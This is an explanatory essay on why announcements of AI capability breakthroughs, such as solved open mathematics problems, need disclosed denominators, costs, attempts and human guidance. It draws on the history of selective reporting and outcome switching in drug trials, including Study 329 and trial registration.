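# Disclosure Standards for Frontier AI Labs' Claims of Capability Breakthroughs

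## Why an announced success is hard to interpret without the failures

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general AI models. They sometimes make capability claims, which are public statements that one of their systems can do, or has done, something new. A disclosure standard would set out what a lab must publish alongside a claimed success, above all how many problems it tried, what the computing cost, how much people helped and which runs failed. AI has no settled equivalent of the rules medicine adopted for drug trials to counter selective reporting, which is the habit of publishing some results and not others depending on how they came out.

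Solutions to open problems, which are questions no mathematician had answered, get much of the publicity. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Labs also announce record scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers, and describe long projects that a system carried out with little supervision. Anthropic's Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 copies of the company's Claude model had written a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) for $20,000. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes an 11-day project in which dozens of copies rewrote the theorem's proof in Lean, a programming language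 that lets a computer check a proof line by line.

People outside the labs use these announcements as evidence. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, lists an OpenAI result in geometry among the year's main pieces of evidence on how soon artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, might arrive. A single announcement can also move the point from which a forecast starts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from a research group that tracks AI, gives the baseline for one hard mathematics benchmark as 2%, or 24% after OpenAI's o3 model. (The median forecast for that benchmark, 40%, landed almost exactly on the eventual 40.7%, so the ambiguity did no visible harm there.)

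Investors can also look at revenue, but the roughly $600 billion that Wiblin estimates the industry is spending on data centres and other capital in 2026 is partly a bet on what later systems will be able to do. Governments have a stake because any rule that applies only above some level of ability requires measuring that ability. Scientists have to decide how to work, and *Navigating the AI crisis* (Aougab, 2026) is a guide for mathematics graduate students deciding whether to use AI. Aougab wrote it after a few weeks in which discussion of the subject had, in his word, "exploded".

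### Five gaps in the public evidence

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the written version of a July 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, treats the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template with blanks. Some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, manage some tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Each "some" can be filled in differently, so people who argue over whether "AI can do mathematics" may be arguing over different claims. A typical announcement specifies the tool and the problem, and may establish that the answer is correct, but it often omits the expense, the supervision and the success rate.

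Tao named four weaknesses in the public record. The first was reporting bias, meaning that "successes are announced and failures are not." Earlier, in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, he had described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The same article gives a full count for one project, in which Tao and three colleagues ran AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known answer in 23 of them, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Readers can use those figures to estimate roughly how the system would do on another problem of the same kind.

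Labs also frequently leave out costs, including the number of attempts and the inference compute (the computation a trained model uses while working on a task). This omission matters because thousands of people could try for another proof tomorrow if the first cost $200, whereas a $2 million proof is more like a preview of what may become affordable later.

An announcement can also leave out how much a human guided the model. The optimisation researcher Ernest Ryu told Quanta how he used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question. The model kept producing wrong proofs, so Ryu picked out the correct steps and fed them back in with a new prompt. After about 12 hours over three days he had a proof of a simplified version, and the full result took a few more days. Ryu disclosed all of this. If he had said only that ChatGPT helped to prove the conjecture, readers could not have distinguished his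 case from one in which the model returned a finished proof after a single prompt. Humans gave much less guidance in the Fermat project, and Anthropic quoted examples of it, which were occasional instructions about which piece to do next.

The last item on Tao's list is contamination, the degree to which a solution already existed in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom describe this as a spectrum in *FrontierMath Erdős*. At one end, the model reproduces a whole solution from its training data. Towards the other, it recombines known techniques, as much respectable human research does. Even specialists can find it hard to say where a given proof falls.

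Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős. They restated Tao's four points and added a fifth, that nobody systematically runs different models on the same problems. So when a lab announces a proof in August, outsiders don't know whether the ability was new in August. Perhaps a model from the previous winter could have found the same proof if someone had paid for the attempt, or a competitor's model could find it now. This may be the worst of the five gaps for measuring the speed of progress, which requires testing earlier and later models on the same problems.

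### The missing denominator

Adamczewski and Bloom call an announced list of solutions "a numerator without a denominator". The denominator is everything the lab tried, including the failures.

Suppose a lab announces ten solved problems, having spent $1,000 of compute on every problem it tried, solved or not. If it tried 12 problems, the system solved 83% of them at $1,200 per solution. If it tried 400, the system solved 2.5% at $40,000 per solution. The announcement would list the same ten solutions in both cases. A mathematician with a similar problem should probably submit it in the first case, but in the second she should expect 39 failures for every success.

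In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematics results, which it described as "a selection". It estimated that the tokens (the units of text for which users pay) needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in all, or about $200 per result, but it didn't say how many problems it had tried. Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success, but he gave no number either (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems. The rumour has no named source and deserves little weight. If it were true, and each attempt cost about $200, the total would be $100,000, or $10,000 per result, which is fifty times the figure a reader would work out from the announcement.

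On 1 September, Epoch AI complained in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that AI companies "have not disclosed much" about the experiments behind their most impressive mathematics. Five weeks later, OpenAI showed that labs can report how many problems they attempted when they choose to. It published statistics on attempted problems and an estimate of the average compute per result alongside a much larger release, described in its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) put the count at 372 problems with results out of about 4,000 tried, or 9%.

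Even when a lab reports how many problems its system attempted, the success rate depends on which problems the lab chose. A lab can raise the rate by adding easy problems to the list or lower it by adding famous ones. If one system solves 9% of the problems on one list and another solves 2% on a different list, readers learn little about which system is stronger unless they know how the lists compare.

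### Many attempts at the same problem

Counting problems isn't enough either, because a lab can try each one many times. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and let *k* be the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the others, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

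1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success (*p* = 2%) and a lab makes 100 attempts (*k* = 100), the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The lab would very probably have a success to announce, even though its system fails 98 times in 100. Even 35 attempts bring the chance above one half.

Attempts on a single problem are usually not independent. They share the model, the training data, the tools and the problem itself, and if the proof needs an idea that the model never comes up with, the hundredth attempt will probably lack it too. Suppose, in another invented and extreme case, that a model always solves two problems in every hundred and never solves the other 98. Its average success rate is 2%, and 100 attempts on one problem picked at random also have only a 2% chance of producing a solution, because the other 99 attempts repeat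 the result of the first. If the attempts were independent, the chance would be 87%. It would also be about 87% if the lab made one attempt at each of 100 problems drawn at random from a large pool.

Real systems fall in between. When *p* varies between problems, putting the average *p* into the formula gives an upper limit on the average chance of success, because each additional attempt helps less on easy problems and little on nearly hopeless ones. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Of the tasks that models complete half the time on average, they complete about a third every time, a third sometimes and a third never. If attempts were independent, ten attempts at such a task would have a 99.9% chance of success, but under METR's rule no number of attempts would raise the chance above about two thirds. Adamczewski and Bloom saw a similar split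 when they ran one OpenAI model repeatedly. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts but solved none of 56 others in 172 attempts.

Dependence between attempts can also help, because some scaffolds (the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and repeated tries) let later attempts build on earlier ones. In the Fermat project, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the work, but about 7% of the substantive lines in the finished proof came from those attempts. Calling the successful run "one attempt" would leave out the earlier work it used. So the number of attempts is ambiguous unless the lab also says how they were spread over problems and whether later attempts had access to earlier ones.

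Running a benchmark repeatedly and publishing only the best score inflates the result. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best of ten independent runs will on average be about three points above the model's true mean. If a lab publishes only that run, the published score is misleading even though the model did achieve it.

### Whether a result is correct, and what it shows about the system

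Whether a result is right is a separate question from what the system that produced it can do. In mathematics, Lean can go most of the way to settling the first question. If Lean accepts the proof, and the formal statement matches the original problem (which people still have to check), then the theorem holds, even if it was picked out of 4,000 attempts. Medicine is different, because a drug's unpublished trials bear directly on whether the drug works.

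Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls AI's best mathematical results "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. One good example refutes the claim that no AI system could do this, however many other attempts failed. But a single checked proof doesn't show how often the system succeeds, at what price, or with how much help, which is mostly what forecasts and risk assessments need.

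Another invented example shows how information is lost. Suppose an observer can't tell whether a system solves 80% of problems of a certain kind or 2.5%. If the lab keeps trying fresh problems until it has ten solutions and then announces them, both systems eventually lead to the same announcement, so it gives the observer no reason to favour either hypothesis. Suppose instead that the lab had said beforehand that it would try 12 problems, and the system solved exactly ten. If the problems are independent, the chance of that result is about 28% for the stronger system and about six in a quadrillion for the weaker one. The same ten solutions are therefore strong evidence about the system only in the second case.

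How far a low success rate counts against a system depends on how much work it takes to sort good answers from bad. With an automatic checker, a 2% rate may be good enough, because a computer discards the 98 failures in every 100 attempts and nobody has to read them. If the output is a medical plan or a business strategy, someone has to examine all 100, and the same rate is close to useless. This is one reason to be careful about generalizing from mathematics. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, objects to companies using particular mathematical tasks as measures of their products' general reasoning. Wiblin describes a mechanism that supports this objection. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, so AI tends to improve fastest in those fields, and a success there may be a poor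 guide to performance in others.

The difficulty of the problem also matters, and the word "open" is a weak indicator of it. According to Bloom, many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and forgotten, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of known techniques. Solving such a problem may mostly show that few people had worked on it. Bloom makes exceptions for a few, including the unit distance conjecture, a famous question about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, which specialists had attacked in numerous papers.

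A list of failures could also lead outsiders to underestimate a model if it omits how much the lab spent on each problem. After the August announcement, Brown said that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each problem and could use much more compute. Failure to solve a problem with $200 of compute is weak evidence about what the same model would do with $20,000.

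## Drug trials: unpublished studies and switched outcomes

Medical researchers have measured how much unpublished failures can mislead people. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer problem" for researchers' habit of publishing positive results much more readily than negative ones. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts his worst case, in which journals were filled with the 5% of studies that had found an effect by chance, while the other 95% sat in file drawers.

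The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has records of unpublished trials of drugs on the American market. A company that wants approval for a drug must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application. It must state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data, and name the primary outcome, the measure by which the trial will be judged. Afterwards it must submit the results, good or bad, along with the raw data. Anyone who obtains the FDA's reviews can therefore compare them with the published journal articles.

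### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles on those trials. In the trials, 12,564 patients had received either the drug or a placebo (a dummy pill). For the eight older drugs, the team used paper copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. If they couldn't find an article on a trial, they wrote to the manufacturer. Few articles named a primary outcome, so the team used whichever result the article presented first.

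| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of the 51 journal articles reported positive results. Unpublished trials explain only about half of the gap. If every article had matched the FDA's judgment, 37 of the 51, or 73%, would have been positive. The rest of the gap comes from 11 trials that the FDA did not consider positive but that the journals presented as successes.

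The team also compared effect sizes, meaning the difference between the average results on drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. The overall effect size was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was 32% too high. For individual drugs the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of eight points, the drugs' advantage over placebo would be about 2.5 points rather than 3.3. This error also affects later research, because a trial with just enough patients to detect an effect of 0.41 would need about 75% more to detect 0.31 equally reliably.

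All 12 drugs beat placebo when the team pooled the FDA's data, so selective reporting had exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had not submitted the negative trials or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted as unpublished a few trials that had appeared in print. Trial size doesn't explain the pattern, because published and unpublished trials had about the same number of patients.

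Antidepressants may be one of the worse cases, since similar comparisons for schizophrenia and anxiety drugs found less of the same bias. The bias also occurs outside psychiatry. A review called *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples in 40 medical conditions.

### Withheld studies, switched outcomes and spin

Companies and researchers can obscure a disappointing trial result in three ways. They can withhold the trial from publication. They can publish it but switch outcomes, presenting a different primary outcome from the one they named in advance without saying so. Or they can report the planned outcome but describe the failure as a success, which medical researchers call spin.

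*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examines these mechanisms separately in 105 antidepressant trials, including the 74 above. The FDA considered 52 of the trials negative or questionable, and 27 of those never appeared in a journal. Another ten were published as positive because their authors had left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped primary and secondary ones. Five more reported a negative result but had an abstract concluding that the treatment worked. At most ten of the 52 were therefore clearly reported as negative in a journal.

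All three mechanisms have counterparts in AI. A lab withholds studies when it announces the problems its system solved and leaves out the ones it failed on. It switches outcomes if it tests a model on several benchmarks, or scores one benchmark in several ways, and chooses the headline figure after seeing the results. Describing the proof of a special case as a solution to the whole problem would be spin. A complete list of attempts would expose the withheld failures, but it wouldn't reveal a switched outcome unless the lab had also recorded its chosen measure beforehand. Neither precaution rules out spin, so readers have to check the lab's wording against the full result.

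There is some evidence that reporting can improve. In a follow-up study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, about the same share as in the earlier study, and journals published all 15 as positive. Journals published seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. It disappeared when the team counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, although that restriction favours the doses that had done well.

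Six of the other eight negative trials were never published, and five of those tested a single drug, vilazodone. The remaining two tested desvenlafaxine. An article pooled them, used a method other than the primary one to account for patients who dropped out, and reported a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's results, the effect size was 0.10 and could easily have been due to chance. They think new rules on registering trials and reporting results played a major part in the overall improvement, but lawsuits and bad publicity came in the same years, so the improvement might have happened anyway.

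### How switching outcomes produces false positives

Trials usually measure many outcomes. A depression trial might record total scores on several scales, answers to individual questions, the doctor's overall impression and the number of patients who relapse. By convention, researchers call a difference between drug and placebo statistically significant if a drug with no effect would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. Each test of a drug with no effect therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive.

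If researchers test 20 outcomes, the drug affects none of them and the tests are independent, the formula for repeated attempts at a problem applies, with *p* = 5% and *k* = 20. The chance of at least one "significant" result is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

The researchers then present the one outcome that succeeded as their article's main result and leave out some or all of the others. Readers think the test had a 5% risk of a false alarm, but the full procedure had a 64% risk.

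In practice the risk is usually lower. The standard test counts differences in both directions, so half of the false positives would make the drug look worse than placebo. The chance of at least one false positive that favours the drug is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. Outcomes measured on the same patients also tend to be correlated, which lowers the chance further, but it stays above the advertised level unless the outcomes are nearly identical.

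Researchers can avoid the problem by naming one primary outcome in advance and treating the others as leads for later studies. Or they can apply a stricter threshold to each test. With 20 outcomes, a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5% keeps the overall risk of a false positive just below 5%. A benchmark score that a lab picks from 20 needs the same kind of correction, but a computer-checked proof doesn't.

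Detecting a switched outcome requires the trial's original plan, which ethics committees keep on file. For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) went through the paper files of the committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg. They found 102 randomised trials that had been approved in 1994–95 and had led to journal articles, and they compared each article with the trial's protocol, which sets out its design and planned analysis. The median trial had 27 outcomes. With 27 independent tests at the 5% significance level, a useless drug would have a 75% chance of at least one false positive.

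For 82 of the trials, the protocol or the article defined a primary outcome. In 51 of them (62%), there was a major discrepancy in primary outcomes between the two documents. The article reported a primary outcome as secondary or didn't label it in 26 trials, and omitted one in 20. In 12 trials it presented a lesser outcome as primary, and in 11 it introduced a primary outcome that the protocol didn't mention. Some trials had more than one of these changes. Researchers had formally amended a primary outcome with the committee in only two trials.

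Researchers can have good reasons for changing a plan, so the 62% figure doesn't measure how many articles were misleading. The stronger evidence of bias is that statistically significant outcomes were more likely to be fully reported, with odds 2.4 times as high as for other outcomes. For harmful effects the ratio was 4.7, but that estimate comes from only 18 trials, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 12.

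Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left out any outcomes. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, but the protocols and articles showed that they had. Those who later explained why they had omitted measures of benefit most often cited a lack of statistical significance, clinical importance or space. Asking a lab whether it has reported everything may therefore be a poor substitute for seeing its records, even if everyone answers in good faith.

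Public registers later let anyone make a similar check without access to a committee's files. In 2009 Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology published in journals in 2008. Fewer than half were adequately registered, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Adequate registration meant an entry made before the trial ended that clearly stated the primary outcome, according to the Society of Hospital Medicine. Of the 147 trials that met this standard, 46 (31%) published a different primary outcome from the one registered. Mathieu and colleagues could assess the effect of the change in 23 of these trials, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result.

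Mathieu's 31% and Chan's 62% don't show a trend, because they cover different fields and different kinds of document. Mathieu's figure also covers only trials that researchers had registered properly. No reliable comparison was possible for the rest, which made up more than half of the sample.

### Study 329

Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, in adolescents. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), paid for it. Between 1994 and 1997, doctors at 12 centres randomly assigned 275 patients aged 12 to 18 to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or placebo. Martin Keller and colleagues published the results in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" for major depression in adolescents.

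The protocol named two primary outcomes, both measured on the Hamilton scale, on which a higher score means worse depression. One was the average fall in score. The other was the share of patients who "responded", meaning their score ended at eight or below or fell by at least half. The protocol also named six secondary outcomes. Paroxetine did not significantly beat placebo on any of the eight outcomes.

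The article also reported eight outcomes, but only four of them came from the protocol. Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008) reconstructed the substitution in *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, using internal company documents made public by a class action lawsuit. The p-value in the table is the probability that an ineffective drug would produce a difference from placebo at least as large as the one observed.

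| Outcome in the 2001 article | Status in the protocol | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton score of eight or below | Not listed | 0.02 |
| Response | Primary | 0.11 |
| Depressed mood, one item of the Hamilton scale | Not listed | 0.001 |
| Depressed mood, one item of a diagnostic interview | Not listed | 0.05 |
| One of the two best ratings of overall improvement | Not listed | 0.02 |
| Depression scale of the same interview | Secondary | 0.07 |
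| Average rating of overall improvement | Secondary | 0.09 |
| Change in total Hamilton score | Primary | 0.13 |

All four of the new outcomes were significant. The four they replaced had p-values between 0.15 and 0.54, and one of these, the relapse rate, favoured placebo. The company had tested at least 27 outcomes. If the drug did nothing and the tests were independent, one or two of the 27 would be significant on average, and four or more would be significant about 4% of the time. But the outcomes overlapped heavily, and four of the eight in the table come from the same scale, so one chance difference between the groups could have made several significant at once. The four positive results therefore don't establish a benefit, though they don't rule out a small one.

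The switch happened over several drafts. The first draft called all eight outcomes primary, and later ones called them "depression-related". These drafts treated a score of eight or below as a separate outcome, "remission". After one journal rejected the article, the authors dropped that label but kept the favourable figure, putting it where readers would expect the response rate. A reviewer at the second journal then asked them to state the primary outcomes. They did, but listed "response (i.e. primary outcome measure)" among the results on which paroxetine had beaten placebo. The true figure, p = 0.11, was in the main table, but the company's sales representatives received a memo promising "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety".

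The reporting of side effects was closer to spin. Eleven patients on paroxetine had serious adverse events, compared with two on placebo. A company scientist acknowledged in a draft that the doctors had considered worsening depression, hostility and other problems related or possibly related to treatment. The published version listed only one event, a patient's headache, as related to the drug.

In *Restoring Study 329* (2015), Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, including Jureidini, reanalysed the trial according to its original protocol. Hamilton scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The 1.6-point gap was well below the four points that the protocol had set as clinically meaningful, and an overall test of the three groups gave p = 0.20. The team found no errors in the company's calculations for the planned measures of benefit. The two analyses reached opposite conclusions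 about whether the drug worked almost entirely because they counted different outcomes.

Le Noury and colleagues' count of harms differed from the company's. The 2001 article reported suicidal or self-injuring behaviour in five patients on paroxetine and one on placebo, mostly under the heading "emotional lability". Le Noury and colleagues counted 11 on paroxetine and two on placebo. To check the records, they had to read about 77,000 pages of scanned forms through a remote connection to GSK's system, and they managed to review the forms of 93 patients.

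Keller, Birmaher and colleagues (2016) rejected the reanalysis in *Response from the authors of the original Study 329*. They pointed out that Jureidini had been an expert witness against GSK, and that the reanalysts had chosen which patients' forms to read and had included the weeks when patients were coming off the drug. These are fair reasons to doubt the exact figure of 11, and Le Noury and colleagues accept that other coding choices would give different numbers. But the company's internal report had counted seven cases on paroxetine, two more than the original article.

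Keller and colleagues said they chose the new outcomes before learning which patients had received which treatment, because specialists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale suited young people. That would be a good reason, but Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the analysis plan that supposedly contained these choices and never received it. Jureidini and colleagues found no mention of one of the four outcomes in documents from the first eight months after the researchers learned the treatment assignments. A dated copy of the plan held by a third party would have settled the dispute.

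In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents and helping to prepare a misleading journal article. The article is still in print. The journal first attached a warning to it in September 2025, after a lawyer sued for its retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, and in April the journal was still reviewing the article, almost 25 years after publishing it.

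## Trial registers: what compulsory preregistration changed

Preregistration is meant to prevent disputes like the one over Study 329's outcomes. Researchers record their question, method and measure of success before anyone knows the results, and a third party keeps the dated record. Since 1997 lawmakers and journal editors have made this compulsory for a growing share of drug trials, and American law now also requires publication of the results.

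### The register, the journals, the law and the checklist

The FDA Modernization Act of 1997 created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public American database, and required researchers to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. The site opened in 2000 (Kirillova, 2012, *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*). An entry must contain the trial's purpose, its design and locations, who may take part, whether it is still recruiting, and its primary and secondary outcomes. The site keeps old versions of each entry, so readers can look up which outcomes the researchers named before the trial began.

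A registered outcome needs a measurement time as well as a name. If a trial measures depression after four, eight and twelve weeks, the researchers have three chances to find a difference. They can pick the best of the three afterwards if they registered only "depression score", but not if they registered "Hamilton score after eight weeks".

Sim and Detmer (2005), in *Beyond Trial Registration*, described compliance as incomplete even where the law required registration. That year, the member journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which include several of the most prestigious, stopped considering any trial for publication unless the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, call this the key reason researchers began to use registers more. That seems plausible, because academics need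 publications for their careers and companies want journal articles to show to doctors. The register had 118,602 entries by January 2012 and 316,342 by September 2019.

A register of plans shows that a trial took place, but readers still need its results. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) therefore required researchers to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last patient's final visit for the primary outcome, whether or not a journal published an article. Phase 1 trials, which are usually small early tests of safety, are exempt. For years nobody could say exactly which other trials the law covered. The government clarified this in a detailed regulation, the Final Rule, which took effect in 2017. The first results under it were due in January 2018.

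CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist of what an article about a randomised trial must include. Researchers and journal editors first published it in 1996 and revised it in 2001, 2010 and 2025 (*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*). The current version has 30 items (Hopewell, Chan et al., 2025, *CONSORT 2025 statement*). In a new section on open science, authors state where readers can find the registration, the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. Authors must report every outcome they named in advance. They may change outcomes after the trial has started, but must disclose and explain the change. Articles must also include a diagram showing how many people entered the trial, received each treatment, dropped out and were counted in the analysis, which gives readers the denominator within a single trial.

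### Fewer positive results after registration

The most striking evidence that registration helped comes from large heart trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements, each costing more than $500,000 a year and funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

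In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on a measure of heart disease other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, the success rate might have stayed at around half. This is consistent with outcome switching having produced many of the earlier successes. The earlier articles also left more room for choice, because seven of the 30 did not specify a primary outcome.

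Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. The share of trials using a placebo barely changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so the pattern is unlikely to come from newer trials comparing drugs with effective treatments, which are harder to beat. Unpublished failures are also an unlikely explanation, since researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. Industry involvement was very common after 2000, but it would probably make results more positive.

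Other explanations are harder to rule out. Ordinary heart care was improving, so a new treatment could add less benefit. The NHLBI also became much more involved in designing and running trials at about the same time. Kaplan and Irvin say their data can't show that registration caused the change.

Their table of trials gives two further reasons for caution. First, 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, when the register opened, so most of those researchers must have registered after starting their trials but before publishing. Registering late can still stop researchers from choosing an outcome after seeing the results, but it is a weaker safeguard than "preregistration" suggests. Second, five of the earlier trials found a significant reduction in deaths from all causes, compared with at most one of the later ones. These numbers are too small to establish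 a real decline, but because researchers can't easily redefine death, a decline would suggest that the treatments themselves, or the patients' other care, had changed too. Registration probably explains part of the fall from 57% to 8%, but nobody knows how much.

Psychologists have tried a stricter version called a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Under ordinary preregistration, researchers can still abandon a disappointing study, and the journal can still reject it. With a registered report, neither has a reason to wait for the results before committing to publication.

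Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports with that in each of 152 ordinary psychology articles. Results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is oddly high. Researchers conventionally aim for studies large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If every hypothesis in the ordinary articles had been true, and every study had met that standard, about 80% of the results would have been positive. To reach 96% without any selection, psychologists would have needed much larger studies than the convention requires and almost no false hypotheses. The 44% is easier to believe. With the same 80% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false positive, it would mean that about half of the hypotheses were true (0.8 × 0.52 + 0.05 × 0.48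 ≈ 0.44).

The gap between 96% and 44% probably overstates the format's effect, though. Researchers choose whether to write a registered report, and they may prefer it for hypotheses they doubt, because it guarantees that a negative result will be published. Scheel and colleagues suggest only that less selective publication and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the gap.

### Registered outcomes that articles left out

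Medical journals that require registration don't necessarily check articles against the register. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues checked all 67 trials that five leading journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They compared each article with the trial's protocol or, if no protocol from before the trial was public, with its register entry. All five journals were listed as CONSORT endorsers. The team accepted any change of outcome that an article disclosed. If a change was undisclosed, they sent the journal a letter asking for a correction.

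| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undisclosed new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

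Thirteen of the trials (19%) left out a primary outcome. Articles reported only 55% of the secondary outcomes that researchers had named in advance, and they added 365 new ones without saying they were new. The 58 letters make the situation look somewhat worse than it was, because CONSORT has no threshold for importance and one missing secondary outcome was enough to prompt a letter. The *New England Journal* reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes correctly, so most of the complaints about it must have concerned lesser outcomes. There were too few trials from the *BMJ* and *Annals* to conclude much about those journals.

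The editors' replies help explain why the problem persisted. The *New England Journal* told Goldacre's team that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT and that it lacked the space to print every outcome. *JAMA* also cited lack of space. Yet both journals printed outcomes that nobody had registered. *JAMA* added that errors in a register were more a matter for those who run it. Editors at *Annals* said they preferred protocols to registers, but none of their five trials had a public protocol dating from before the trial began. The *New England Journal* also suggested that interested readers could make the comparison themselves, which had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial.

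The *New England Journal*'s detailed defence of one trial showed how easily even experts can get such a comparison wrong. The researchers had registered a blood test four weeks after treatment ended, and the editors insisted that the article included it, but they were looking at a test from the fourth week of treatment. In the end, the 58 letters led to one formal correction of misreported outcomes, in the *BMJ*.

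Goldacre and colleagues were not neutral about transparency, and two of them had campaigned for it with the *BMJ*. But they put every coding sheet online, where authors and editors had a strong motive to find mistakes, and they know of only two errors among 756 discrepancies. They also followed their own rule by disclosing in their article that, late in the project, they had added two outcomes that weren't in their protocol.

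COMPare doesn't show that registration had no effect. A 2015 review found that the typical share of trials with some discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31%. COMPare's 19% counts only missing primary outcomes, so comparing the two figures can't establish a trend.

### Late results and unused fines

The duty to post results has also worked only in part. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre wrote software to identify every trial with results due under the Final Rule, and in September 2019 there were 4,209 (*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, 2020). Researchers had posted results on time for 41% of them and at any time for 64%, which left 1,523 trials with no posted results. The share posted on time had been flat since July 2018.

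Even so, this may be an improvement. A 2015 study found that sponsors (the companies, universities or agencies legally responsible for a trial) posted results on time for 13% of trials and at any time for 38%. That study came before the Final Rule and included some trials that the law did not cover, so the true gain is uncertain.

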